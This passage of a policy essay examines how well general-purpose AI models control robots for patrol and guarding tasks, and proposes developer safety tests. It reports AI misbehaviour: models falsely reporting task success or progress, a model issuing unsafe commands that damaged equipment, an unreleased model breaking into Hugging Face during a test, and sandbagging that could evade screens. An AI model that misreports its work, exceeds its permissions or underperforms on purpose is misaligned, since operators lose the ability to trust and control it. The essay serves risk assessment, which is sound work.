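Supervision beat the VLA alone on all three, the reverse of July's result. But π0.5 was weak on these tasks, and the researchers had deliberately chosen mostly RoboDojo tasks where it did badly. The formula predicts a gain in such cases even if the supervisor is no better than before. Astra could still make π0.5 do worse on tasks where it was competent. On a household task with a coffee mug, π0.5 succeeded three times out of five alone but never succeeded under supervision.

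Success also depends on how the general-purpose model and the VLA divide the work. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on 20 RoboLab tasks in three setups, with 60 runs each. Astra succeeded 54 times alone and 58 times when it refined every movement the VLA proposed, a difference small enough to be chance. It succeeded only 35 times when it could choose which steps to hand over entirely, because it handed most of them to a VLA that often couldn't do them.

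Testing only the general-purpose model or only the VLA can therefore give a misleading picture of a robot's guarding ability. A VLA trained on one building's doors might fail in the next building, and a general-purpose model could recover some of the lost performance. But the model could also make the robot worse at handling the doors the VLA was trained on.

### Three tasks close to a patrol

In the navigation tasks, the model steers a robot dog by sending forward, sideways and turning speeds to a walking policy, and it receives images from a forward-facing camera. The eleven tasks include mazes, gaps that may be too narrow for the robot, and invisible walls. Mythos Preview got the best score, 54 out of 100, with its highest reasoning setting. With low reasoning it scored 40, about the same as Opus 4.6's best result.

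In the search task, the robot looks for a red sphere hidden behind obstacles in a walled arena 12 metres on each side, and its score depends on how efficiently it searches. A guard checking a yard after an alarm does something similar. The model must remember which corners it has already checked, or it will keep going back to them. Unlike the sphere, an intruder could move into a corner after the robot had left it.

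Another task is returning from memory. The robot follows coloured markers along a winding path, the markers vanish, and it has to walk back to where it started. One way to do this is to keep adding up its movements:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + d_t\cos\theta_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + d_t\sin\theta_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance the robot walks in step $t$ and $\theta_t$ is its heading. A mistake about distance shifts the estimated position once, but an uncorrected mistake about heading makes every later step wrong too. Opus 4.7 scored 11 points higher on this task than Opus 4.6. But on the invisible walls, the score fell from 15% for Opus 4.6 to 3% for Opus 4.7, so improvement on one part of a patrol is weak evidence of improvement on the others.

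The task most like a patrol sends the robot round a loop of four waypoints while the test software secretly distorts the model's commands. Real robots drift too, for instance when their feet slip. Suppose the distortion adds 3° to every right-angle turn on a square route with 10-metre sides. After four turns the robot's heading is off by 12°, which puts it about two metres off course over the next side alone. To keep the robot on its route, the model has to detect from the pictures that the robot isn't where the commands should have taken it.

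Berman and colleagues found that models reliably fail when they have to keep track of space for a long time. A compass reading, given as text with each picture, was the most useful aid and raised the score in every configuration they tried. A crosshair and a coloured overlay showing distance did little. Replacing the forward camera with a view from behind and above the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. On individual tasks, this view helped where the robot had to track its own position, including on the four-waypoint patrol.

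A real patrol robot would normally have a compass and often a map, so a score of 54 without them probably understates what the same model could do on a real patrol. But the arena contained no people, which made it easier than most buildings in that respect.

Astra navigates better than the July models seemed to, although the tests differ. The Galbot team gave it a forward camera but no compass, position or map. It followed written directions to the goal in 46 of 50 runs on one dataset and found a named type of object in 41 of 50 on another. The best specialised system they tested on the same episodes managed 36 and 33. Astra's searches were inefficient, because when it found the object, the shortest route was on average about half as long as the one it took. The simulator also let it slide along walls when following directions, which made success easier than it would be for a real robot.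 None of these runs required Astra to find its way back from memory or repeat a patrol while its commands drifted, so they don't show whether the weaknesses on those tasks remain.

### How much of a score comes from the interface

By late 2026, published success rates for general-purpose models controlling robot arms ranged from almost nothing to nearly 100%. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists three: 5.5% on LIBERO in Embody, 32% on ten LIBERO tasks with an added tool, and 96.7% on three LIBERO tasks with a different interface. It points out that the studies used different tasks, models and interfaces, so a forecaster can't simply extrapolate a trend from these rates.

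The first two figures are for Mythos Preview. The tool was a cursor that the model could move over the gripper camera's image to identify the object at that point and get its distance. On the ten tasks, it raised success from 6% to 32% without any change to the model. Like the compass, it supplied missing information about position. Depth maps and object outlines contained similar information but made little difference.

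Other studies have used newer models and changed only the interface. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Astra's success rate rose from 65% to 83% with sharper pictures. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist had earlier cut the rate to 30%. Wang and colleagues ran Astra in two coding tools, and it solved 34% of their tests in OpenAI's Codex and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Success still depends heavily on the model, not just the interface. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Astra the same controls on all 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time and Astra 22.5%.

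A helpful interface may also matter less as models improve. Sharma and colleagues replaced plain pictures and distance data with a three-dimensional workspace where a model can try a position before moving. This raised Claude Fable 5.1's score from 36.8% to 43.6%, but Astra's only from 48.3% to 49.8%, and roughly doubled the cost. In a related result, Berman and colleagues found that older Claude models did better when another model described the scene in words, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly better with the pictures.

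Testers should keep the interface fixed when measuring progress between model generations, but try several interfaces and report the best result if they want to know what a determined owner could achieve. Embody does some of both, but a single composite score doesn't separate the two measurements.

### Simulators that wait for the model

Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models could produce 0.2 to 0.4 a second, which was 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while a model worked out its next command.

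A rough model of falling shows why. A standing robot behaves somewhat like a pole balanced on its end. If its weight is at height $h$ and it starts with a small tilt $\theta_0$, the tilt grows as

$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With the weight at 0.7 metres, a tilt of one degree reaches 45 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. At the speeds above, the first correction would arrive after 2.5 to 5 seconds, by which time the robot would be on the floor.

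Berman and colleagues wanted to know what a faster version of the same model could do, and pausing the simulation is reasonable for that question. But the results don't show what anybody could have deployed that July. Later tests have an even larger gap between simulated and real time. When the Galbot team had Astra plan a humanoid's whole-body movements, 30 seconds of simulated motion took 250 calls averaging almost 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. The robot still didn't reach its goal, which a specialised planner had reached in 13 seconds.

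The delay does less harm when the model writes a program or instructs a walking policy, because that software reacts at its own speed. The arm doesn't fall over while it waits either, so Berman and colleagues left its simulation running. A patrol robot would still be slow to decide. Turns with one or two pictures usually took 5 to 15 seconds without extended reasoning. An intruder walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover 7 to 21 metres in that time. Turns at high reasoning settings typically took 15 to 60 seconds, and the best navigation score came from one of those settings.

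Wang and colleagues measured what the pause is worth. They gave models the same 54 tasks involving motion, first with a simulator that waited and then with one that kept running, in some cases at reduced speed:

| Model | Solved with pauses | Solved without pauses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 4 |

The order of these three models stayed the same, but two of them lost more than half their successes. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the exact losses are uncertain. The models also changed how they controlled the robot. In a sample of attempts across the whole exam, when the simulator waited, they mostly chose one short batch of movements at a time, but when it didn't, they wrote programs in 97% of attempts. A paused test may therefore measure a different way of controlling the robot than a model would use on a street.

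A simulator can also restore a scene after a mistake. Berman and colleagues reset the robot between balancing attempts, and only a few models ever balanced it well on the first attempt. Wang and colleagues ran Astra on 391 tasks under realistic limits and then relaxed those limits. Astra's success rate rose from 28% to 53% with unlimited resets, and from 28% to 45% when it knew the exact position of every object. A guard can look up a door's position on a floor plan, but can't restart an encounter after letting somebody through.

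### Trials on physical robots

To check the simulation, Berman and colleagues repeated one navigation task with a real Go2. The robot started with its back to an overturned table, about 25 feet away and marked with a large blue X, and had to walk to within a metre of it. Models usually turned the robot until the table came into view and then approached it. Many stopped too early, as they had in simulation. Older models let the robot drift to one side and walk past the table while reporting that it was getting closer.

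The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers ran too few physical trials to give success rates, so the trials don't show whether the simulation ranks models correctly or accurately predicts how often they succeed. Every model failed the hallway loop, where the researchers again saw failures of vision and memory. Models missed the openings to corridors, or acted as if they had turned a corner when they hadn't.

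Other failures depended on details that a tidy simulated arena lacks. Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot towards the table's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped it. In another run, Opus 4.6 treated a small bin to the left of its crosshair as out of the way, but the bin was directly ahead. The robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

Anthropic's drone tests provide better support for simulation. In simulation, Claude Fable 5 was weak only at mapping, and poor mapping also stopped the real drone from moving between rooms. Its strengths in simulation carried over to the real drone too. This evidence comes from one model in one office.

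Results from real robot arms are mixed. Astra succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on Wu and colleagues' four tasks. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40% success rate for Astra on a different set of tasks. It moved simple objects reliably but failed every trial of some tasks that required exact positioning. Astra also had the top score in the simulated part of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which has no penalty for breaking a gripper. They stopped their physical tests because it kept giving unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

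A simulator also has a grader that can check what actually happened. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, models wrongly reported success on 24% to 39% of the steps they attempted, and the grader marked those steps as failures. On a night patrol, the operator might have only the robot's report that it had locked the gate. Physical trials with an independent check on the lock would show how often such reports were wrong.

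## Developers' safety frameworks: whether to add tests of physical tasks

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published its robot experiments as research, and its framework did not require them. If frameworks covered guard-like tasks, developers, who see a new model first, could give a warning. Whether that would be worth the effort depends largely on how much general-purpose models contribute to robots, most of which other companies build.

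### Risk domains in the current frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping people with basic technical training to make and use them, and replacing the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. Another concerns misaligned AI, which has goals its developers did not intend, in positions where it could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A model would reach the last, automated research, by doing or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset "the global balance of power". Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

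Anthropic's threshold treats robotics as a field of research, so it covers inventing better robots, not using existing ones. For now Anthropic tests models only on AI research, because they are probably strongest at it and it is easier to assess, though it still forms a view on the other fields. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic was not worried that Claude Mythos 5 would "dramatically accelerate" research in energy, weapons or robotics. But a model that is far from replacing a robotics laboratory could still be able to steer a robot dog along a fence.

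OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories", for which OpenAI tests new frontier models before release, and five "research categories", for which it is still working out the threat or how to measure it. The April 2026 version of Google's framework keeps the four domains from 2025 and adds a lower tier of thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe.

The EU has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its work fits that code and California's law on frontier AI. The areas it lists are OpenAI's own account of its duties, and the code may cover more.

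| Framework | Risk domains | Closest it comes to robots or seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Robotics as a research field, and the global balance of power |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | None |
| Google, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment | None among the domains |
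| OpenAI, for the EU code and California | Cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | None among the areas listed |

None of these lists includes coups. Anthropic's phrase about the balance of power fits rivalry between countries better than a ruler's power over his own citizens. Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers have controls that stop even their own chief executive from getting round the rules on how people may use a model. Such controls would hinder an insider who wanted to help a coup, but not a government that had obtained the model legally.

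The choice of domains also affects the law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The laws may therefore also omit risks that the companies leave out. The lists of domains can still change. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024, and Google says it is still considering whether to add other domains.

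### Robot tests in recent system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, assesses three tracked categories and also covers subjects such as mental health, hallucinations and whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. Robot control isn't a tracked category, even though outside researchers have since found Astra to be among the best models for controlling robots. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, assesses the same three categories.

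Anthropic tests robot control. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) mentioned "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" alongside software migrations and problems in black-hole physics. The post uses robot scores as evidence of what customers can do with the model. Treating the same scores as evidence of risk would take almost no extra work, although tests chosen for research or marketing may not include the tasks most relevant to guarding.

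### Whether better general-purpose models make better robots

Robot progress is "only weakly coupled" to progress in frontier models, according to *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. Most robot laboratories train their own models on their own data. They use a small vision-language model to interpret commands and recognise objects, and existing small models do that well enough. A new frontier model therefore seldom leads directly to a better robot. π0.7 also uses a small vision-language model, with only 4 billion parameters.

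The same paper suggests that, beyond some level of ability, frontier models might control robots themselves or greatly improve how engineers train robot models. Either would improve robots without the usual step of collecting more recordings, so forecasts that extrapolate from data and model size could underestimate the pace of progress.

The paper came out on 17 August 2026, and OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September. With identical controls, Astra has far outperformed GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. So frontier models can now control robots themselves, at least in simulators that pause while the models compute their next action. There is less evidence that they can improve the training of robot models. It includes the few simulated football matches that models won with walking policies they had trained.

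A tester can measure how much a robot's performance depends on its general-purpose model by replacing that model while keeping the robot, its other software and the tasks the same. Google DeepMind's planner tests came close to this, and the newer planner did better even when a person carried out the movements. But a better planner can't help a robot whose hand slips or whose battery runs out.

"Weakly coupled" was probably a fair description of the robot industry as a whole in the summer of 2026. It still fits balance and precise handling, but it is much less accurate for searching, route-finding and recovering from mistakes, which a patrol depends on heavily.

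### Arguments for and against adding the tests

Developers can test a model before releasing it. If a new model suddenly made existing robots more capable, counts of robots sold would not reflect the change. Tests before release might reveal it, giving governments somewhat longer to respond.

A developer that doesn't measure an ability has to guess at it, and developers sometimes guess wrong. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low" because it is less certain after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to its August 2026 risk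 report.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give a more specific reason in their report on AI-enabled coups. They want safeguards on general-purpose robots that people could convert for military use, and they want outsiders to test how well models do military research. Tests of physical tasks would help show when these robots had become easy to convert.

OpenAI tracks a capability closely if its risk meets five criteria, and machine guarding meets some more clearly than others. The risk must be plausible, and the soldiers' reluctance in Seoul makes it plausible. It must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A coup in which machines prevented bloodshed might not qualify, no matter how much freedom people lost. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to undo, and a ruler who no longer needs soldiers could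 be very hard to remove.

The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have brought it about in the same way, on the same scale and at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Rulers in 2021 could use police to seal off a parliament, so the outcome is new only if it is described as happening without willing police. The remaining criterion, that testers can measure the capability, is the hardest to meet because nobody has checked any robot benchmark against real guarding.

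This combination fits OpenAI's research categories better than its tracked ones. OpenAI puts nuclear weapons in a research category, partly because it can't study them fully without classified information. A developer could treat machine guarding the same way. It would publish what it learned and improve the tests, but it wouldn't yet hold back a release because of a score that nobody knows how to interpret.

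One objection to adding physical tasks is that most robot makers have no safety framework. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Physical Intelligence, Figure and Unitree are not among them. A warning system that covered chatbots but not the robots' own models would miss a breakthrough at any of these three companies. But the twelve include Google and NVIDIA, which build robot models, and Amazon, which uses robots in its warehouses. Developers on the list also make the general-purpose models that customers connect to other companies' robots. The gap is therefore a better reason to extend testing to robot makers than for the listed developers not to start.

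Counting robots could be a cheaper and more reliable source of warning than testing models. A ruler who wants ten thousand patrol robots has to buy or build them, then house, charge and repair them. Suppliers and customs officers might notice, and satellite images might show the activity. But delivery firms, warehouses and traffic police are also buying robots for ordinary reasons, and a count can't distinguish a fleet that can only follow preset routes from one that could search a building after a software update. Counting therefore works best together with tests of what the newest software can do on the robots already sold.

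Physical trials are also expensive. They need robots, a building, volunteers and insurance, and the staff who run them could be studying biological weapons instead. Simulated trials are much cheaper. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A few hundred simulated patrols for each major model would presumably use a small fraction of what the monitoring uses.

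A published score might also advertise the capability to the wrong customers. A police ministry could use it to choose the model that is better at guarding a doorway. Developers already publish robot results to attract buyers, so they can no longer keep the subject quiet, but a ranking of models by guarding ability would be more useful to a ruler than one by laundry folding. A developer could publish the test method and whether the model passed, and give the details only to regulators and outside reviewers. Anthropic already redacts parts of its risk reports on public-safety grounds.

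On balance, the arguments support a cheap test for every major model and don't yet support expensive physical trials for all of them.

### What a new model adds to existing robots

A police force with robot dogs, ready-made walking software and last year's AI model can already do some patrolling. Marginal risk is the extra risk that a new model adds to what people could do without it. For guarding, one way to express it is the number of willing people the model makes unnecessary:

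$$\Delta = N\,(H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}})$$

Here $N$ is the number of robots and $H$ is again the average number of people who must cooperate for one robot to work, first with the best software already available and then with the new model.

Suppose, as before, that 1,000 patrol robots need 200 people at a time, 100 to answer the robots' calls for help and 100 to maintain them. A model that halves the calls would reduce the total to 150, and one that eliminates them would reduce it to 100. Better software could not reduce it further unless robots also learned to repair one another.

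If the old software can't do the job at all, the comparison is with human guards instead. If 1,000 guards would otherwise have stood at those posts, the new model makes 850 people unnecessary rather than 50.

How much a model helps also depends on who uses it. A large state with its own engineers could write much of the software anyway. A faction that had seized a few hundred robots of different makes, and had nobody willing to program them, would gain far more. In the robot dog experiment, Claude needed minutes for programming that took an inexperienced team hours. An assessment should therefore specify the kind of user as well as the robot.

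All three developers let marginal risk affect their decisions, but on different conditions. Google considers the risk from releasing a dangerous model likely to be low if similar models are already available with few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it has to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. Anthropic has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain the benefits of going ahead. If marginal risk is a major part of the case, Anthropic's board and a separate trust with oversight powers must approve the risk report.

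Comparing each model only with its latest rival can hide a large total change. If ten successive models each cut the number of people a fleet needs by a fifth, each developer could truthfully report a modest difference, but a fleet that once needed 1,000 people would now need $1{,}000 \times 0.8^{10}$, or about 107.

OpenAI avoids this in its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, where it compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. For robots, a fixed baseline would have the opposite fault, because it would credit the newest model with five years of improvements in legs and batteries. Testers could report both comparisons. The change since the last model would help a developer decide whether to release the new one, and the change since 2021 would be more useful to a parliament that wants to know how much has changed in its country.

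### A three-step assessment

Developers already use most of the methods that an assessment of guarding ability would need. OpenAI runs cheap automated tests on its models and follows up with "deep dives", such as expert trials, when it needs more evidence. Google sets alert thresholds meant to flag a model that may reach a dangerous level of capability before its next full assessment. A hypothetical scheme for patrol robots could combine automated tests, alert thresholds and deep dives.

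The test would begin in a simulated yard with no people. The model controls a robot dog through a ready-made walking policy, using a camera, a map and a compass. It has to guide the robot round four points while its commands drift, find the way back after the markers vanish, and report which of several gates is open. These are harmless inspection tasks, so the model has little reason to refuse them. It may steer the robot directly or write a program to do so. The model that followed a person with a drone succeeded by writing software, and a test that allowed only direct steering would have missed that ability.

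The pass mark should be lower than the ability that would cause concern, because short tests are noisy. Suppose a test consists of 40 independent patrols, and a model should go on to the next step if its true success rate is at least 50%. With a pass mark of 20 successes, a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would pass only about 56% of the time. With a pass mark of 16, it would pass about 92% of the time. About one in nine models with a true rate of 30% would also pass, but the only consequence would be a longer simulation.

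The developer should run this screen because it has the model first and can repeat the test during training. Outsiders should design the yards and keep them secret, or the model may learn the layouts in training, as policies memorised LIBERO's scenes. The screen could still miss a model that deliberately does badly. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and studies it as a research category. The screen would also miss skill with doors and any crude method that works in a real building, such as parking a heavy machine in the entrance.

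A model that passes would move to a simulated building with doors, stairs and several people, some of whom try to get past the robot. Testers connect it to the best pretrained policies they can obtain, including a VLA for opening and shutting things. The simulator keeps running while the model computes its response. The testers record how often somebody gets in, how often the robot asks for help and how often it wrongly reports that a door is locked. To estimate what the new model adds, they repeat the runs with the previous general-purpose model, and again with the pretrained policies alone, and compare the results.

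The main weakness here is that the simulated intruders can use only tricks that somebody programmed or trained into them. Simulated forces may also be inaccurate, so a door that resists a simulated push may give way to a real shoulder. Results depend on the choice of VLA too, because a general-purpose model can make a competent VLA worse and a poor one better. Testers should try more than one VLA and report the best result.

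Outside specialists should run the second step, preferably with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Biology provides a precedent. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation tested several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. It found that an early version, with the outer layer of filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release.

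OpenAI has also begun to let outside assessors work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of them specialises in robots, so a robotics laboratory would have to join them to test physical tasks.

Physical trials would follow only if the system kept the simulated intruders out in, for example, half the runs. One commercial robot dog would guard a doorway in an empty building while volunteers in padded clothing tried to walk through. The robot could move, speak, shut the door and call for help, but it could not grab or strike anybody. It would move at low speed, and a staff member would hold an off switch. An observer who didn't know which software was running would record who got in and how often people had to help the robot.

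The trial needs to compare the robot running the new model with the same robot running older software, and with the same robot switched off and parked in the doorway. If the parked robot keeps out as many people as the active one, the new model has added nothing to the robot's ability to guard that door.

Even a careful physical trial would understate what a ruthless owner could do with the robots. Volunteers know that the robot won't hurt them, so they have little reason to obey it. Testers can't measure the effect of real fear, and they shouldn't try to. A trial in one building for a few hours also wouldn't show how a fleet performs in a week of rain, against a crowd of thousands or when somebody is jamming its radio links.

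A university or a public testing laboratory with an ethics board would be better suited to run this step than a developer with a product to sell. Preparations would rarely fit into the 18 days that SecureBio had, unless the site and the robot were kept ready all year. The trials could instead follow the schedule of Anthropic's risk reports, which come out every three to six months, but a model might then be on sale before anyone had tested it physically.

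Doing the steps in sequence saves money. If a simulated screen cost $10,000, a fuller simulation $100,000 and a physical trial $500,000, then 20 screens, five simulations and one trial would cost $1.2 million a year, compared with $10 million for physical trials of all 20 models. But a sequence also misses more capable models than a single step does. If each step independently catches 90% of the models that could guard a building, the full sequence catches $0.9^3$, or about 73%. Testers could send a random fifth of the models that fail the first screen on to the second step. This would catch few additional capable models in any one year, but over time it would show how often the screen missed capable models.

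A developer also needs to decide what it will do when a model reaches a given score. If it hosts the model, it could limit how many robots one customer may connect to it, or ask for a reason before allowing a large fleet. Such limits are harder to apply to governments. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that companies are badly placed to police how governments use their models, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data. It suggests laws that limit how much autonomous force one person can command, or that require several people to authorise its use. It also suggests giving the US Congress's audit office more capacity to inspect military and intelligence AI.

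Legislators and their auditors should receive the results of a guarding test at the same time as the ministry in charge of the police. The ministry might read a pass as a recommendation to buy, and legislators and auditors could still set rules for fleets before the police order them.
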